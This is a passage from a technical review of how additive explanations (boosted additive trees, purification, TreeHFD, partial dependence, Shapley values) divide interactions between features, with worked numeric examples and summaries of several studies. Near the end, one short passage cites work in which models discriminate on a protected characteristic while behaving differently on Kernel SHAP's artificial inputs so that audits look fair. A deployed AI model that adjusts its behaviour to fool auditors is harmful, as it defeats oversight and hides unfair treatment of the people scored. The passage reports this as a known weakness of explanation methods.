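### Learning rate, early stopping and regularisation

Nori and colleagues use a very low learning rate "so that feature order does not matter". With a rate of 0.01, the first tree for feature 1 raises its curve by only 0.08 in our example, so the first tree for feature 2 is fit to almost the same residuals as if it had come first. The curves from the two orders then never differ by more than a few hundredths.

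A low rate also requires many more training passes. The rises for features 1 and 2 are about 4.5 and 3.4 after 100 passes, 6.1 and 4.1 after 300, and 6.4 and 4.0 after 1,000. At first, the curves grow in the ratio of the conditional-mean curves, 8 to 6.67, and only later approach the ratio of 6.4 to 4. Stopping early therefore makes the curve for feature 1 too flat and the two features look more alike than they do in the additive projection. The curve for feature 2 is also too flat at first, but after about 175 passes its rise slightly exceeds the limit of 4 before coming back down. People stop early because the last passes on real data tend to fit noise.

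If two columns are identical, the learning rate affects how boosting divides the effect between them, even after the fit has converged. Suppose the target is 10x₁ and the data contain an exact copy of feature 1. Every split of the 10 between the two columns fits equally well. The column that is fitted first gets all 10 at a learning rate of 1, but only 5.03 at a rate of 0.01, with the other 4.97 going to its copy.

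Recent versions of the software no longer cycle through the features in the original way. InterpretML's documentation lists a default learning rate of 0.04 and a default "greedy ratio" of 10, which means ten greedy steps for every cyclic one. A greedy step updates the feature with the largest estimated improvement. According to the project's notes on GitHub, cyclic rounds also refresh these estimates, and a setting determines whether those rounds change the curves. In our example, if improvement means the drop in squared error, purely greedy steps would all go to feature 1 until its curve had risen by about 2.5. The limits are still 6.4 and 4, but a model stopped early would favour the stronger feature more than cyclic boosting does.

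Regularisation, a penalty on large effects, can change the limit. If we add 0.1·(a² + b²) to the mean squared error, the best rises in the example are 4.8 and 3.3. For identical columns, the same penalty favours an even split, because 5² + 5² is less than 10² + 0². A quadratic penalty on only the values of each new tree makes the steps smaller but does not change the limit. Two of the three averaging variants that Fang and colleagues study also shrink the curves, to at most half their proper size for learning rates up to 1, so a final step scales the curves back up.

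Fang and colleagues also tested the uncertainty bands that come from refitting an explainable boosting machine on resampled data. On simulated additive functions with 5 to 20 features, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 29 to 51% of the time. Small differences between two fitted curves may therefore mean little, even when the bands around them look narrow.

### Nearly identical columns

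When Tan and colleagues doubled the bicycle rentals in one temperature range, the curves for temperature and "feeling" temperature both gained a bump. They also raised the target by 1.0 wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, on a scale where the original network's typical error was 0.38, and the humidity curve recovered the increase. Humidity's strongest correlation with any other feature is only 0.346, with wind speed. The two changes differed in size and kind, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the correlation between the two temperature features caused the bump in the "feeling" temperature curve.

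The network may have learned the doubling from both columns, but cyclic boosting could also have spread the bump across them by itself. A simpler example, with straight lines instead of trees, shows how. The target equals one standardised column. A second column, not used to compute the target, has a correlation of 0.988 with the first, the same as between the two temperature columns. The additive projection has slopes of 1 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.04, the slopes after 100 passes are about 0.53 and 0.47, and the second slope takes about 1,400 passes to fall to 0.25.

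The correction is slow because the wrong answer, slopes of 0.5 and 0.5, leaves an error of only 0.6% of the target's variance. Early stopping would probably end the training before boosting removed that error. Purely greedy boosting would always choose the correct column in this noiseless case, but noise could easily change the choice between two such similar columns.

Changing temperature while holding feeling temperature fixed would test the network directly, but on combinations of the two that hardly ever occur. Partial dependence has the same weakness.

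### Credit for a feature outside the interaction

With two features, the additive projection is the sum of the constant and main effects in Hooker's decomposition. With three or more dependent features, the projection can differ from that sum, because the interaction between features 1 and 2 may be correlated with feature 3. Hooker's conditions only make that interaction uncorrelated with every function of feature 1 alone or feature 2 alone.

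Suppose we add a third feature, which F ignores, to the two-feature example under distribution A. Feature 3 is on in 90% of the cases where the first two features match and in 10% of the cases where they differ. Any two of the three features are independent. Boosting gives the first two curves a rise of 5 each, as before. But F's average prediction is 4.5 when feature 3 is on and 0.5 when it is off, so feature 3's curve rises by 4. Adding this curve lowers the mean squared error from 6.25 to 2.25.

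The third column's boosted curve captures most of the pure interaction between the other two columns. Partial dependence gives the third column a flat curve, because changing that column never changes the prediction, and Hooker's decomposition also gives it zero. The boosted curve is correct as part of the best additive approximation, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses.

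### Models with pair terms

Adding terms for pairs of features lets the model represent interactions directly, but the fit no longer determines how effects are divided between the single-feature curves and the pair terms. Two common learners handle this differently.

In depth-two boosting, each tree can have two levels of splits, so each leaf can depend on two features. A single such tree reproduces the two-feature example exactly, with 10 in one leaf and 0 in the others. If we store the tree as a table for the pair, both single-feature curves are flat and the whole effect counts as interaction. Lengerich and colleagues note that this learner does not favor main effects.

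GA2M, the method behind explainable boosting machines with interactions, first fits the single-feature curves and then fits pair terms to the residuals. Under distribution B, if the first stage runs to convergence, the curves rise by 6.4 and 4, and the pair term contains only the pure interaction. If the first stage stops after one pass starting with feature 1, the curves rise by 8 and 3.33. The pair term then fits residuals of 0.67, −6, −1.33 and 2, which still include a correction to feature 1. The predictions are perfect in both cases.

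### Purification, step by step

Lengerich and colleagues developed purification to move such leftovers back into the curves. It applies to any model made of tables, and trees can always be written as tables. For a pair of features, the steps are:

1. For each value of the first feature, take the weighted average of the cells in that slice of the table.
2. Subtract the average from every cell in the slice and add it to the first feature's curve at that value.
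3. Do the same for each value of the second feature.
4. Repeat until every slice averages to zero.
5. Centre the two curves by moving their averages into the constant.

No step changes a prediction, because the algorithm adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another. (The printed formula for the average doesn't divide by the total weight of the slice, but the text calls it a weighted mean, which requires that division.) If the model has three-feature tables, the algorithm first moves their averages into the pair tables.

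Here are the steps for the depth-two tree under distribution B, before the final centring.

| Step | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 | Both on | Only 1 on | Only 2 on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average by feature 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average by feature 2 | 8 | 3.33 | 0.67 | −6 | −1.33 | 2 |
| Average by feature 1 again | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 | −5.33 | −2 | 1.33 |
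| Limit | 6.4 | 4 | 1.2 | −4.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 |

Purification produces the same rises as cyclic boosting with a learning rate of 1, because both subtract the same averages from the same remainder. Boosting does this while fitting the model, and purification does it afterwards. The result of purification doesn't depend on how the fitted model divided the effect, so the AND and OR versions of the function end up the same.

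One pass is enough if the weights are equal along the rows or columns of the table, as Lengerich and colleagues prove, and also if the weights are independent. For other weights, they state that the unpurified amount at least halves with each round of row or column averages, but this can't be true in general. For example, two yes/no features might match in 98% of cases, with 49% in each matching combination and 1% in each mismatched one. Their correlation is then 0.96, and each round leaves 96% of what the previous one left, so halving the remainder takes 17 rounds. The algorithm still converges, and nearly all of the effect moved in the first iteration in the simulations, but strongly correlated features need more rounds than the theorem implies.

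Lengerich and colleagues also show that purification is linear. If a model averages many fitted copies, purifying each copy before averaging gives the same result as purifying only the average, as long as the weights are the same.

### Which weights?

Purification requires a weight for every cell. Lengerich and colleagues compare uniform weights, each cell's share of the training data, and a compromise called Laplace weights, which adds the two together. For the ten rows that represent distribution B, Laplace weighting adds one imaginary row to each cell.

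| Weights | Rise of feature 1 | Rise of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 5 |
| Laplace | 5.84 | 4.55 |
| Shares in the data | 6.4 | 4 |

Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of the data as the correct choice, but it is seldom known. When features have many values, most combinations of values appear in few rows or none, so the observed shares are noisy. Uniform weights avoid this noise but give full weight to combinations that never occur.

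The weights also matter for judging experiments on simulated data. An earlier study generated genetic data from five formulas and concluded that random forests are poor at finding interactions. It used x₁x₂ to represent "interaction only" and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ to represent "synergistic" effects. Under uniform weights, both formulas contain the same pure interaction, but each feature's main effect is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpreted the results more favourably, as showing that among interactions of equal strength, the forests tended to find those whose features had stronger main effects.

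### What purification changed in real models

Lengerich and colleagues tried purification on three data sets, using GA2M and boosted trees of depth one and two. The first data set concerned COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that US courts have used in bail decisions. They trained models to predict both the score and whether people reoffended.

Many main effects in the depth-one trees had the opposite sign to those in GA2M and in the purified depth-two trees. After purification, the depth-two trees agreed much better with the other models. The strength of the effects also depended considerably on the weights, but the paper is less clear about whether the weights alone can reverse a sign. It first reports that they occasionally did, and then that they changed only the strengths.

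The depth-one trees had no pair terms to purify, yet their curves differed from those of a GA2M restricted to single-feature curves, which has the same form. If both were trained to convergence on the same rows with the same loss, their curves should match unless some columns are redundant. The difference therefore probably comes from the order of the updates, early stopping or regularisation. An auditor who checks whether a feature raises or lowers the score could reach opposite conclusions from two models of the same form.

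The second data set contains house prices in California, where the depth-two trees had a strong interaction between latitude and longitude. Before purification, the highest prices in the table for this pair were in the Pacific Ocean, where there are no houses. These high values came from the latitudes and longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco, whose effects the trees had stored partly in the pair table. Purification moved these effects into the two single-feature curves, and the ocean was no longer the most expensive area.

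The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains records of intensive-care patients, and the models predicted whether a patient would die during the hospital stay. Purification hardly changed the GA2M curve for age, but it noticeably changed the depth-two trees' curve, by an amount that depended on the weights. Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure related to kidney function, took part in many interactions, and even its GA2M curve changed substantially. Near a value of 50, the curve's shape depended on the weights.

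So fitting the single-feature curves first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the predictions, this roughness must have been in the pair tables, where it was harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that regularising the interaction terms could make the models more accurate as well as easier to read.

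### Decomposing tree ensembles from a data sample

Purification works with whatever weights the analyst supplies, and with many features the distribution behind them is hard to estimate. Bénard designed the TreeHFD algorithm to work directly from a sample of rows. It handles one tree at a time:

1. Collect all the thresholds at which the tree splits each feature. They divide the feature's range into intervals, and the intervals of several features form a grid of cells.
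2. Give each main effect one unknown value per interval and each interaction one unknown value per cell. By default, the algorithm includes only interactions between pairs.
3. Count how many rows of the sample fall into each cell.
4. Choose the unknown values by least squares. The error to minimise includes the gap between the tree's predictions and the sum of the terms, and a penalty for slices of the terms that don't average to zero.
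5. Add up the results for all the trees.

Working tree by tree keeps the grids small. A grid with the thresholds of all the trees would have far more cells, most of them empty. Even the small grids have some empty cells, and the algorithm gives each one the value of its largest non-empty neighbour. The running time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits boosted trees better than deep random forests.

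Because each tree has its own grid, the interactions of the whole model satisfy Hooker's conditions only approximately, but they came close in Bénard's experiments. Bénard fitted boosted trees to nine public data sets, and the main effects and pair terms together accounted for all but 0.1 to 3% of the variance of the predictions. On the seven data sets with results for both this decomposition and the one Tree SHAP produces, the largest correlation between a pair term and one of its own main effects was between 0.003 and 0.07 for this decomposition and between 0.13 and 0.85 for Tree SHAP's.

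Bénard also used a simulation with a known answer, sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where all the features are normal with mean zero, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. The formula has no term in x₂ alone, but Hooker's decomposition gives x₂ the curve 0.4(x₂² − 1), which comes entirely from the product x₁x₂ and has a variance of 0.32. TreeHFD estimated this curve with a mean squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.23 for Tree SHAP. Tree SHAP wasn't designed to estimate this quantity, although it came closer to Hooker's decomposition than to either the marginal or the conditional Shapley decomposition.

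In the California data, TreeHFD's curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which Tree SHAP's curve barely shows. Like purification, TreeHFD describes the fitted model, including any noise it has fit. On the nutrition data set, one of nine, boosted trees explained only 20% of the variance, and Bénard notes that the decomposition inherits their overfitting.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) has since applied TreeHFD to image models. For black-box models that aren't built from trees, Ferrere and colleagues offer a least-squares estimator based on their expansion for continuous features. Like distillation, it needs only a sample of rows and the model's prediction for each, but it fits the interactions together with the main effects.

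## What comparisons of the methods have found

The table compares the curves that the methods give for the two-feature example under distribution B. The last column gives the fraction of the variance of F that the summed curves reproduce, calculated as 1 − MSE/24, where MSE is the mean squared error and 24 is the variance of F.

| Curves under distribution B | Rise for feature 1 | Rise for feature 2 | Mean squared error of the sum | Variance reproduced |
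|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive projection | 6.4 | 4 | 4.8 | 80.0% |
| Averaged Shapley values, marginal reference | 6 | 4.58 | 4.875 | 79.7% |
| Partial dependence | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 79.2% |
| Conditional mean | 8 | 6.67 | 8.0 | 66.7% |

Boosted additive trees reach the result in the first row if they train to convergence. Under distribution A, all four kinds of curve rise by 5 for each feature and have a mean squared error of 6.25.

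The methods in the first three rows differ much more in their attributions to the features than in how well they fit. Partial dependence gives feature 2 a rise 25% larger than the additive projection does, but its error is only 4% larger. Ranking methods by accuracy can therefore easily hide a large difference in how they divide an interaction.

### A synthetic test with independent features

Tan and colleagues ran an early side-by-side test on their function with the terms x₁x₂ and |x₃|^(2|x₄|). The function also has a third interaction term, 1/cos(x₃x₅x₆), and ten independent features, the last two of which have no effect. They simulated 50,000 rows, trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and drew three curves for each feature, one each from distilled boosted trees, partial dependence and averaged Shapley values.

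Tan and colleagues compared the three methods' results with each feature's main effect, which is its own term in the formula, and its total effect, which adds the average of the interaction terms. For x₃, x₄ and x₅, all three methods came closer to the total effect, and the averaged Shapley curves came closest. They concluded that all the allocations are valid and that it isn't possible to quantify which is better.

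This test could not have shown the methods dividing an interaction differently, though that claim may well be true in general. When features are independent, all three methods estimate the same curve, the main effect under the uniform reference. The small differences between them must come from estimation. Tan and colleagues suggest that they arise because trees produce steps and because the Shapley curve at each point averages only the rows with that feature value, while partial dependence uses every row at every point.

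The network also adds errors. Between x₅ = 0 and x₅ = ±1, the term 1/(2 + |x₅|) falls by 0.17, and the average of 1/cos(x₃x₅x₆) rises by about 0.07. A network of this size had a root mean squared error of 0.14 on the same function without its interaction terms, so the curves for x₅ test a very small effect.

The distilled trees and the partial dependence curves for that network both had an error of 0.12, slightly less than the network's. This is probably because they averaged away some of the false interactions it had learned. An explanation can therefore be more accurate than the model it explains, if we score both on the original data.

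### Accuracy on five real data sets

Tan and colleagues also scored explanations against the recorded outcomes in five real data sets. The first two columns of the table give root mean squared errors, where lower is better. The other columns give the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the percentage of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the model gives the positive case the higher score.

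| | Bikeshare (error) | Loan (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Distilled boosted trees | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
| Distilled straight lines | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.91 | 82.06 | 79.16 |
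| Distilled boosted trees with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |

On the bicycle data, the three main methods have almost the same error, which is far above the network's. Adding pair terms lowers the error from 0.98 to 0.60, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the network in squared error. Most of the gap is therefore due to interactions that no set of single-feature curves can represent.

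On the loan data, by contrast, pair terms help only a little, but partial dependence has nearly twice the error of the distilled trees, and averaged Shapley values have more than twice. Interactions alone can't cause this, because the three methods would match even with interactions if the features were independent and the curves well estimated. Tan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of partial dependence to curves that are "much too smooth". But straight lines fitted by distillation are smoother still, and their error is only 3.45. Dependence among the 22 features seems a more likely cause, since distillation adjusts all the curves together and the other two methods don't.

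Before averaging, the Shapley values had errors of 0.37 on Bikeshare and 1.99 on Loan, close to the network's own. This is expected, because the values for each case add up to the network's prediction. Averaging the values into curves loses this accuracy.

On the pneumonia and FICO (credit) data sets, every explanation in the table scores within 0.25 points of the network, and several score slightly above it. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these two data sets about which method divides interactions better.

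More accurate explanations can also be harder to read. Tan and colleagues asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to interpret explanations of the bicycle network. Of the 12 who saw five curves from distilled trees, five mentioned rush hour when describing how demand varies by hour, while none of the 12 who saw a decision tree of depth four did. In another task, where the explanations had only two features, all seven people with a tree could work out how the prediction at 11 o'clock changes as the temperature rises from 15 to 20, but only one of the seven with curves could. The groups were small, and the curves give the same change in the prediction for every hour.

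### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer score explanations against the model's own predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, which is closer to what an explanation is for. For each new row, they read each curve's height at that row's feature values, add the heights to a constant, and compare the sum with the model's prediction. The score is the share of the predictions' variance that the sums reproduce, as in the last column of the first table. A score of 1 means the sums match the predictions exactly, and a negative score means they do worse than always predicting the average.

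Partial dependence and accumulated local effects already give curves. Selbæk and Hammer make curves from Shapley values by dividing each feature's range into 20 bins, averaging the values in each bin and connecting the averages with straight lines. For LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, they first multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean, then follow the same steps.

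The experiment covers 13 real data sets, with 270 to 8,192 rows and 5 to 57 columns, and nine synthetic designs. For each one they trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits of the data. These are the average scores on the real data:

| Curves | Score as drawn | Score with one fitted coefficient per curve |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.798 | 0.823 |
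| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Conditional mean | not reported | 0.781 |

With the curves as drawn, Shapley values beat partial dependence by 0.096 and accumulated local effects by 0.085. Both differences have a p-value of 0.019 after correction for the six comparisons among the methods. The tests cautiously treat each data set as one observation, because its 20 splits share most of their rows. Shapley values did better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets. The 0.011 difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

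Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve to check that the score depends on an explanation's content. Shuffling lowered the score for partial dependence from 0.702 to −0.654 and the score for Shapley values from 0.798 to −0.416. They also tested how often each of six quality scores was higher for an intact explanation than for a damaged version of it. Their own score was higher for the intact explanation 96.7% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best of the six at 98.0%. Two scores that increase when an explanation concentrates on a few features were higher for the intact explanation only about a third of the time.

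### How dependence changes the ranking

The ranking was reversed when features were independent: averaged Shapley values scored below partial dependence on each of the five synthetic designs, by 0.005 on average (p = 0.005). This fits the theory, since partial dependence is the best additive function when features are independent, and averaged Shapley values, as a noisier estimate of the same curves, can only do worse. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking is "entirely a dependence phenomenon".

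The directions of the two results support that conclusion, but the deficit of 0.005 is practically a tie and much smaller than the lead of 0.096. The real data sets also differ from the synthetic designs in ways other than dependence. Three of the synthetic designs would have been a cleaner test, because they vary the correlation while keeping the weight of the interactions fixed. For these, however, the paper reports only the effect of fitting a coefficient to each partial dependence curve. The table shows how much this raises the score, in percent. The first row gives the range over the five independent designs.

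| Correlation between features | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

Refitting doesn't help when the features are independent. It helps more as the correlation grows, except for a small drop at the high end for random forests. In distribution B, where the correlation is 0.41, refitting changes the rises from 6 and 5 to 6.4 and 4 and improves the score by about 1%.

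Selbæk and Hammer think the neural networks and support vector machines gain more because partial dependence evaluates them on combinations of features that hardly occur. Smooth models can give extreme predictions there, while a tree can only predict values it learned from the data. They didn't test this explanation. Trees can have this problem too, as Apley and Zhu showed with a single regression tree.

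Refitting also shrinks the lead of Shapley values on the real data from 0.096 to 0.018, so the partial dependence curves mostly had usable shapes at the wrong scale. The paper estimates that skipping the refit lowers the score by 1 to 2% for the correlations typical of real tables, but refitting raises the paper's average score for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. A few very bad fits may account for much of this increase, because the score has no lower limit.

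Selbæk and Hammer's averages leave out one such fit, a support vector machine trained on telescope measurements. Partial dependence did so badly on it that this single result dominated every average that included it, so they removed the whole data set. They acknowledge that this also removes the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. Tan and colleagues' Magic data set probably comes from the same telescope, and partial dependence did poorly there too, with an AUC of 82.78 compared with 90.75 for distilled trees.

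### Scores above the ceiling

When features are independent, no additive explanation can score higher than the exact partial dependence curves. Selbæk and Hammer use the partial dependence score as a reference for the other methods, and 48% of those methods' results on the real data were above it.

This means that partial dependence was not the best additive function, since those explanations cannot beat the best additive function on the distribution for which it is best. The same thing happens in the first table, where averaged Shapley values reproduce 79.7% of the variance and partial dependence 79.2%, while the best additive function would reproduce 80%.

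The extra 0.5% comes from the Shapley curve's share of the interaction. This share lowers the rise for feature 2 from 5 to 4.58, which is closer to the best value of 4.

Selbæk and Hammer argue that the averaging step doesn't explain the advantage of Shapley values. They point to their conditional-mean curves, which use the same bins but average the raw predictions. These curves score lower than those from the other three methods, although the difference from accumulated local effects is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This shows that binning predictions is not enough to produce good curves, but binning could still contribute to the advantage of Shapley values, because averaging predictions mixes in the effects of correlated features, while averaging Shapley values with a marginal reference adds only a share of the interactions.

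They also compared two versions of Tree SHAP, one marginal and one meant to be conditional, and the scores differed by only 0.0004. In theory, only a conditional reference can give credit to an unused feature, as it did for F = 10x₁. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that a conditional reference can also do this in models that predict the time of an event such as death. Perhaps the two versions scored nearly the same because the conditional one is only a rough approximation. A score for the sum of the curves can also stay the same when credit moves from one correlated feature to another.

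The scale of the output affects these scores too. Selbæk and Hammer explain classifiers in probabilities, where even a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions. Langbein and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard survival model. It is additive in the log-hazard, the logarithm of the momentary risk, but has interactions when its output is a survival probability. Switching to log-odds does not always help, because tree ensembles often predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite and must be cut off somewhere. On one data set where 60% of the predictions were at the limits, partial dependence scored −2.11, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute entirely to the cutoff.

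### Main effects and Shapley values compared

The experiments so far compare how well the summed explanations fit, but Ferrere and colleagues, in their paper on continuous features, compare the credit that individual features receive. They estimated the main effects of Hooker's decomposition for boosted trees and neural networks on five data sets. For each feature, they computed the average absolute size of its main effect as a percentage of the total over all features. They did the same for Shapley values, using Tree SHAP for the trees, and Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, for the networks.

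The percentages based on main effects and those based on Shapley values rank the features similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 for Tree SHAP and 0.93 for each of the other two. The features whose percentages differ are the interesting cases, because Shapley values include a share of the interactions and main effects leave them out.

The lowest correlation, 0.76, is for boosted trees on the hourly bicycle data. If the columns are in the order the paper lists them in, the day of the week gets 1.5% of the total by main effects and 9.9% by Tree SHAP. For the neural network, it gets 2.1% by main effects and 10.2% by Kernel SHAP. The likely reason is an interaction between day and hour. People commute by bicycle on working days, so the day affects the timing of rides more than their average number. Hour and day are almost independent in hourly records, so dependence between them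 can't explain much of the gap.

The rank correlation can be high even when the percentages differ this much. For the neural network on the Californian house prices, the correlation with Kernel SHAP is 0.98, although one feature accounts for 2.9% of the total by main effects and 9.9% by Kernel SHAP. For the network on the electrical grid data, the correlation is only 0.89, but no feature's percentages differ by more than 1.1 points. Several features are nearly tied, so small differences between the methods change their order.

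Ferrere and colleagues also plotted the Shapley values of individual cases around their main-effect curves and described the scatter as noise. Some of the scatter probably is noise, since Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, but it also contains each feature's share of the interactions. On the bicycle data, their decomposition needed pair terms to reproduce 91 to 92% of the variance in the predictions of the network and the boosted trees, so both models' predictions included interactions.

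Another test used a function with known main effects and a third feature that the function ignores. Every method followed the known curves closely and attributed almost no effect to the third feature. This test was easy because the correlations between the features were only 1/6, but a second version with correlations of about 0.5 gave similar results.

### What accuracy can detect about the division

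A score for the accuracy of single-case explanations is the same however an interaction is divided, because each case's contributions add up to the same prediction under every division. Selbæk and Hammer warn about a less obvious version of this problem, which arises when we predict the output for a new case by adding up the Shapley values of each nearby case and averaging the totals. Each total is that nearby case's prediction minus a constant, so invented contributions with the same totals would get the same score.

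Curves can reveal more, but only when features are dependent, since the sharing rule doesn't affect the averaged curves under independence. Here is what happens under distribution B if we keep the marginal reference and change only the sharing rule:

| Share of the interaction given to feature 2 | Rise for feature 1 | Rise for feature 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |
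| Half (Shapley) | 6 | 4.58 | 4.875 |
| All | 6 | 4.17 | 4.83 |

Giving the whole interaction to feature 2 produces the most accurate curves, even though the two features play the same role in the formula 10·x₁·x₂. If feature 1 were the one on in 60% of cases, giving it the whole interaction would be the most accurate. The division that scores best is the one that happens to correct the curves for the dependence in the data.

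Giving credit to a feature outside the interaction can even lower the mean squared error. In the earlier example with a third column that F does not use, giving that column a curve lowered the error from 6.25 to 2.25.

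## What must be chosen before an allocation can be called correct

Accuracy can favour a division that gives the whole interaction to one of two interchangeable features, so calling a division correct requires something more. The results so far suggest this argument:

1. The same F has many decompositions into a constant, main effects and interactions, and all of them give the same predictions.
2. Choosing a reference leaves only one of them. It settles how much of F counts as main effects and how much remains as interaction.
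3. If the explanation may contain only single-feature contributions, a sharing rule has to divide the remaining interaction.
4. F contains neither the reference nor the rule. Two analysts can agree on the output for every possible input and still choose differently, and no further prediction from the model could show that one of them is wrong.
5. "Feature 1 contributes 3.75" is therefore a statement about F, a reference and a rule together. Nobody can check it without knowing all three.

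The third step requires a choice even from analysts who want to treat all features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare Shapley values with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients move all features together along a straight line from the baseline to the case and credit each feature with the changes caused by its own movement. Under both methods, the contributions add up to the total, unused features get zero, and interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit, but the results can still differ. For example, let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, integrated gradients give 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

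If x₁ then rises to 3, the prediction rises from 1 to 2, but the integrated-gradients contribution of feature 1 falls from 1 to 0. Demand monotonicity, a property listed in Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, rules this out. It requires that if F never falls as a feature rises, that feature's contribution doesn't fall either. Shapley values with a baseline satisfy demand monotonicity. But the paper also lists proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to the feature values when F depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the values 1 and 2, integrated gradients give the proportional contributions 9 and 18, while Shapley values give 10 and 17. So an analyst has to decide which property matters more.

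### What does not depend on the choices

Once we fix a reference and a rule, a contribution is either right or wrong. With the marginal reference, equal sharing and distribution B, feature 1's contribution is 3.5 when both features are on. If an algorithm returns 3.2, that value is wrong, perhaps because the algorithm sampled too few cases.

The prediction being explained and the interaction effect I also stay the same under every reference and rule.

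If F has no interaction, baseline, marginal and data-weighted references give the same curve for each feature, up to a constant. Only the conditional reference can give a different curve. For a linear F, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal decomposition equals the one with a baseline at the feature means, even when the features are dependent.

### Weighting by the data

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct weights are the true distribution of the data. They define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that fewer features can't describe, and the amount of variation depends on how often each case occurs. With two features, weighting by the data minimizes the variance of the interaction term, so someone who reads only the main effects loses as little as possible on the cases that occur. They compare this to a "reluctance" principle from statistics, which prefers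 a main effect to an interaction when both predict about equally well.

Hooker's decomposition with these weights seems the best choice for someone who wants to summarise a model's behaviour in a particular population.

The disadvantage is that the summary changes with the population. If the same model is applied to distribution B instead of distribution A, the rises for the two features change from 5 and 5 to 6.4 and 4. An auditor who compares this year's curves with last year's has to hold the weights fixed to tell a change in the model from a change in the people it scores. The weights also have to be estimated, and the estimate can noticeably change the effects, as the purification experiments showed.

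### Overwriting the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal reference with an argument from the theory of causation. Observing that a feature has a certain value is different from setting it to that value. In distribution B, the average prediction is 8 among the cases that have feature 1 on, but 6 if we switch feature 1 on in every case. Judea Pearl's notation marks the second operation with "do":

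E[F | X₁ = x₁] = E[F(x₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁]

E[F | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[F(x₁, X₂)]

The right-hand side of the second line is the marginal reference. With more features, setting one removes its dependence on the others but preserves the dependence among the others.

Janzing and colleagues argue that we can know the effect of setting a feature without a causal model of the world. They distinguish a person's actual attributes from the numbers that the program receives, and those numbers cause the output whatever the causal relations among the attributes may be. An allocation based on the marginal reference therefore describes how the program's output depends on its inputs, and it always gives zero to a feature that the program doesn't use. It doesn't show what would happen to an applicant's score if their income really rose, since that would also change much else about them.

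On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional average, and the marginal average that their software used as an approximation was correct. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from trying to bring the approximation closer to the conditional average.

Janzing and colleagues also defend a result that Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Let F = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If feature 1 equals 2 in 80% of cases and feature 2 equals 2 in 20%, then a case with both at 2 gets contributions of 0.2 and 0.8, although the features play the same role in F. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible because the value farther from its mean moves the prediction farther from the average. That seems right if the aim is to explain how a case differs from the average, but someone who wants equal features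 to get equal credit will need a different reference.

The main drawback, as with partial dependence, is that the calculation uses combinations of values that can't occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. To average over the third feature with the others fixed, we have to compute a prediction at, say, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = −1, although x₃ should be 6.

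Artificial inputs also make deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected characteristic in realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. Each explanation correctly averages the model's outputs, but no applicant would ever receive many of those outputs.

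### What a feature's value reveals

The conditional reference avoids impossible combinations of feature values, at least in theory. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when we learn a feature's value. Langbein and colleagues repeat a common slogan that marginal explanations are "true to the model" and conditional ones are "true to the data".

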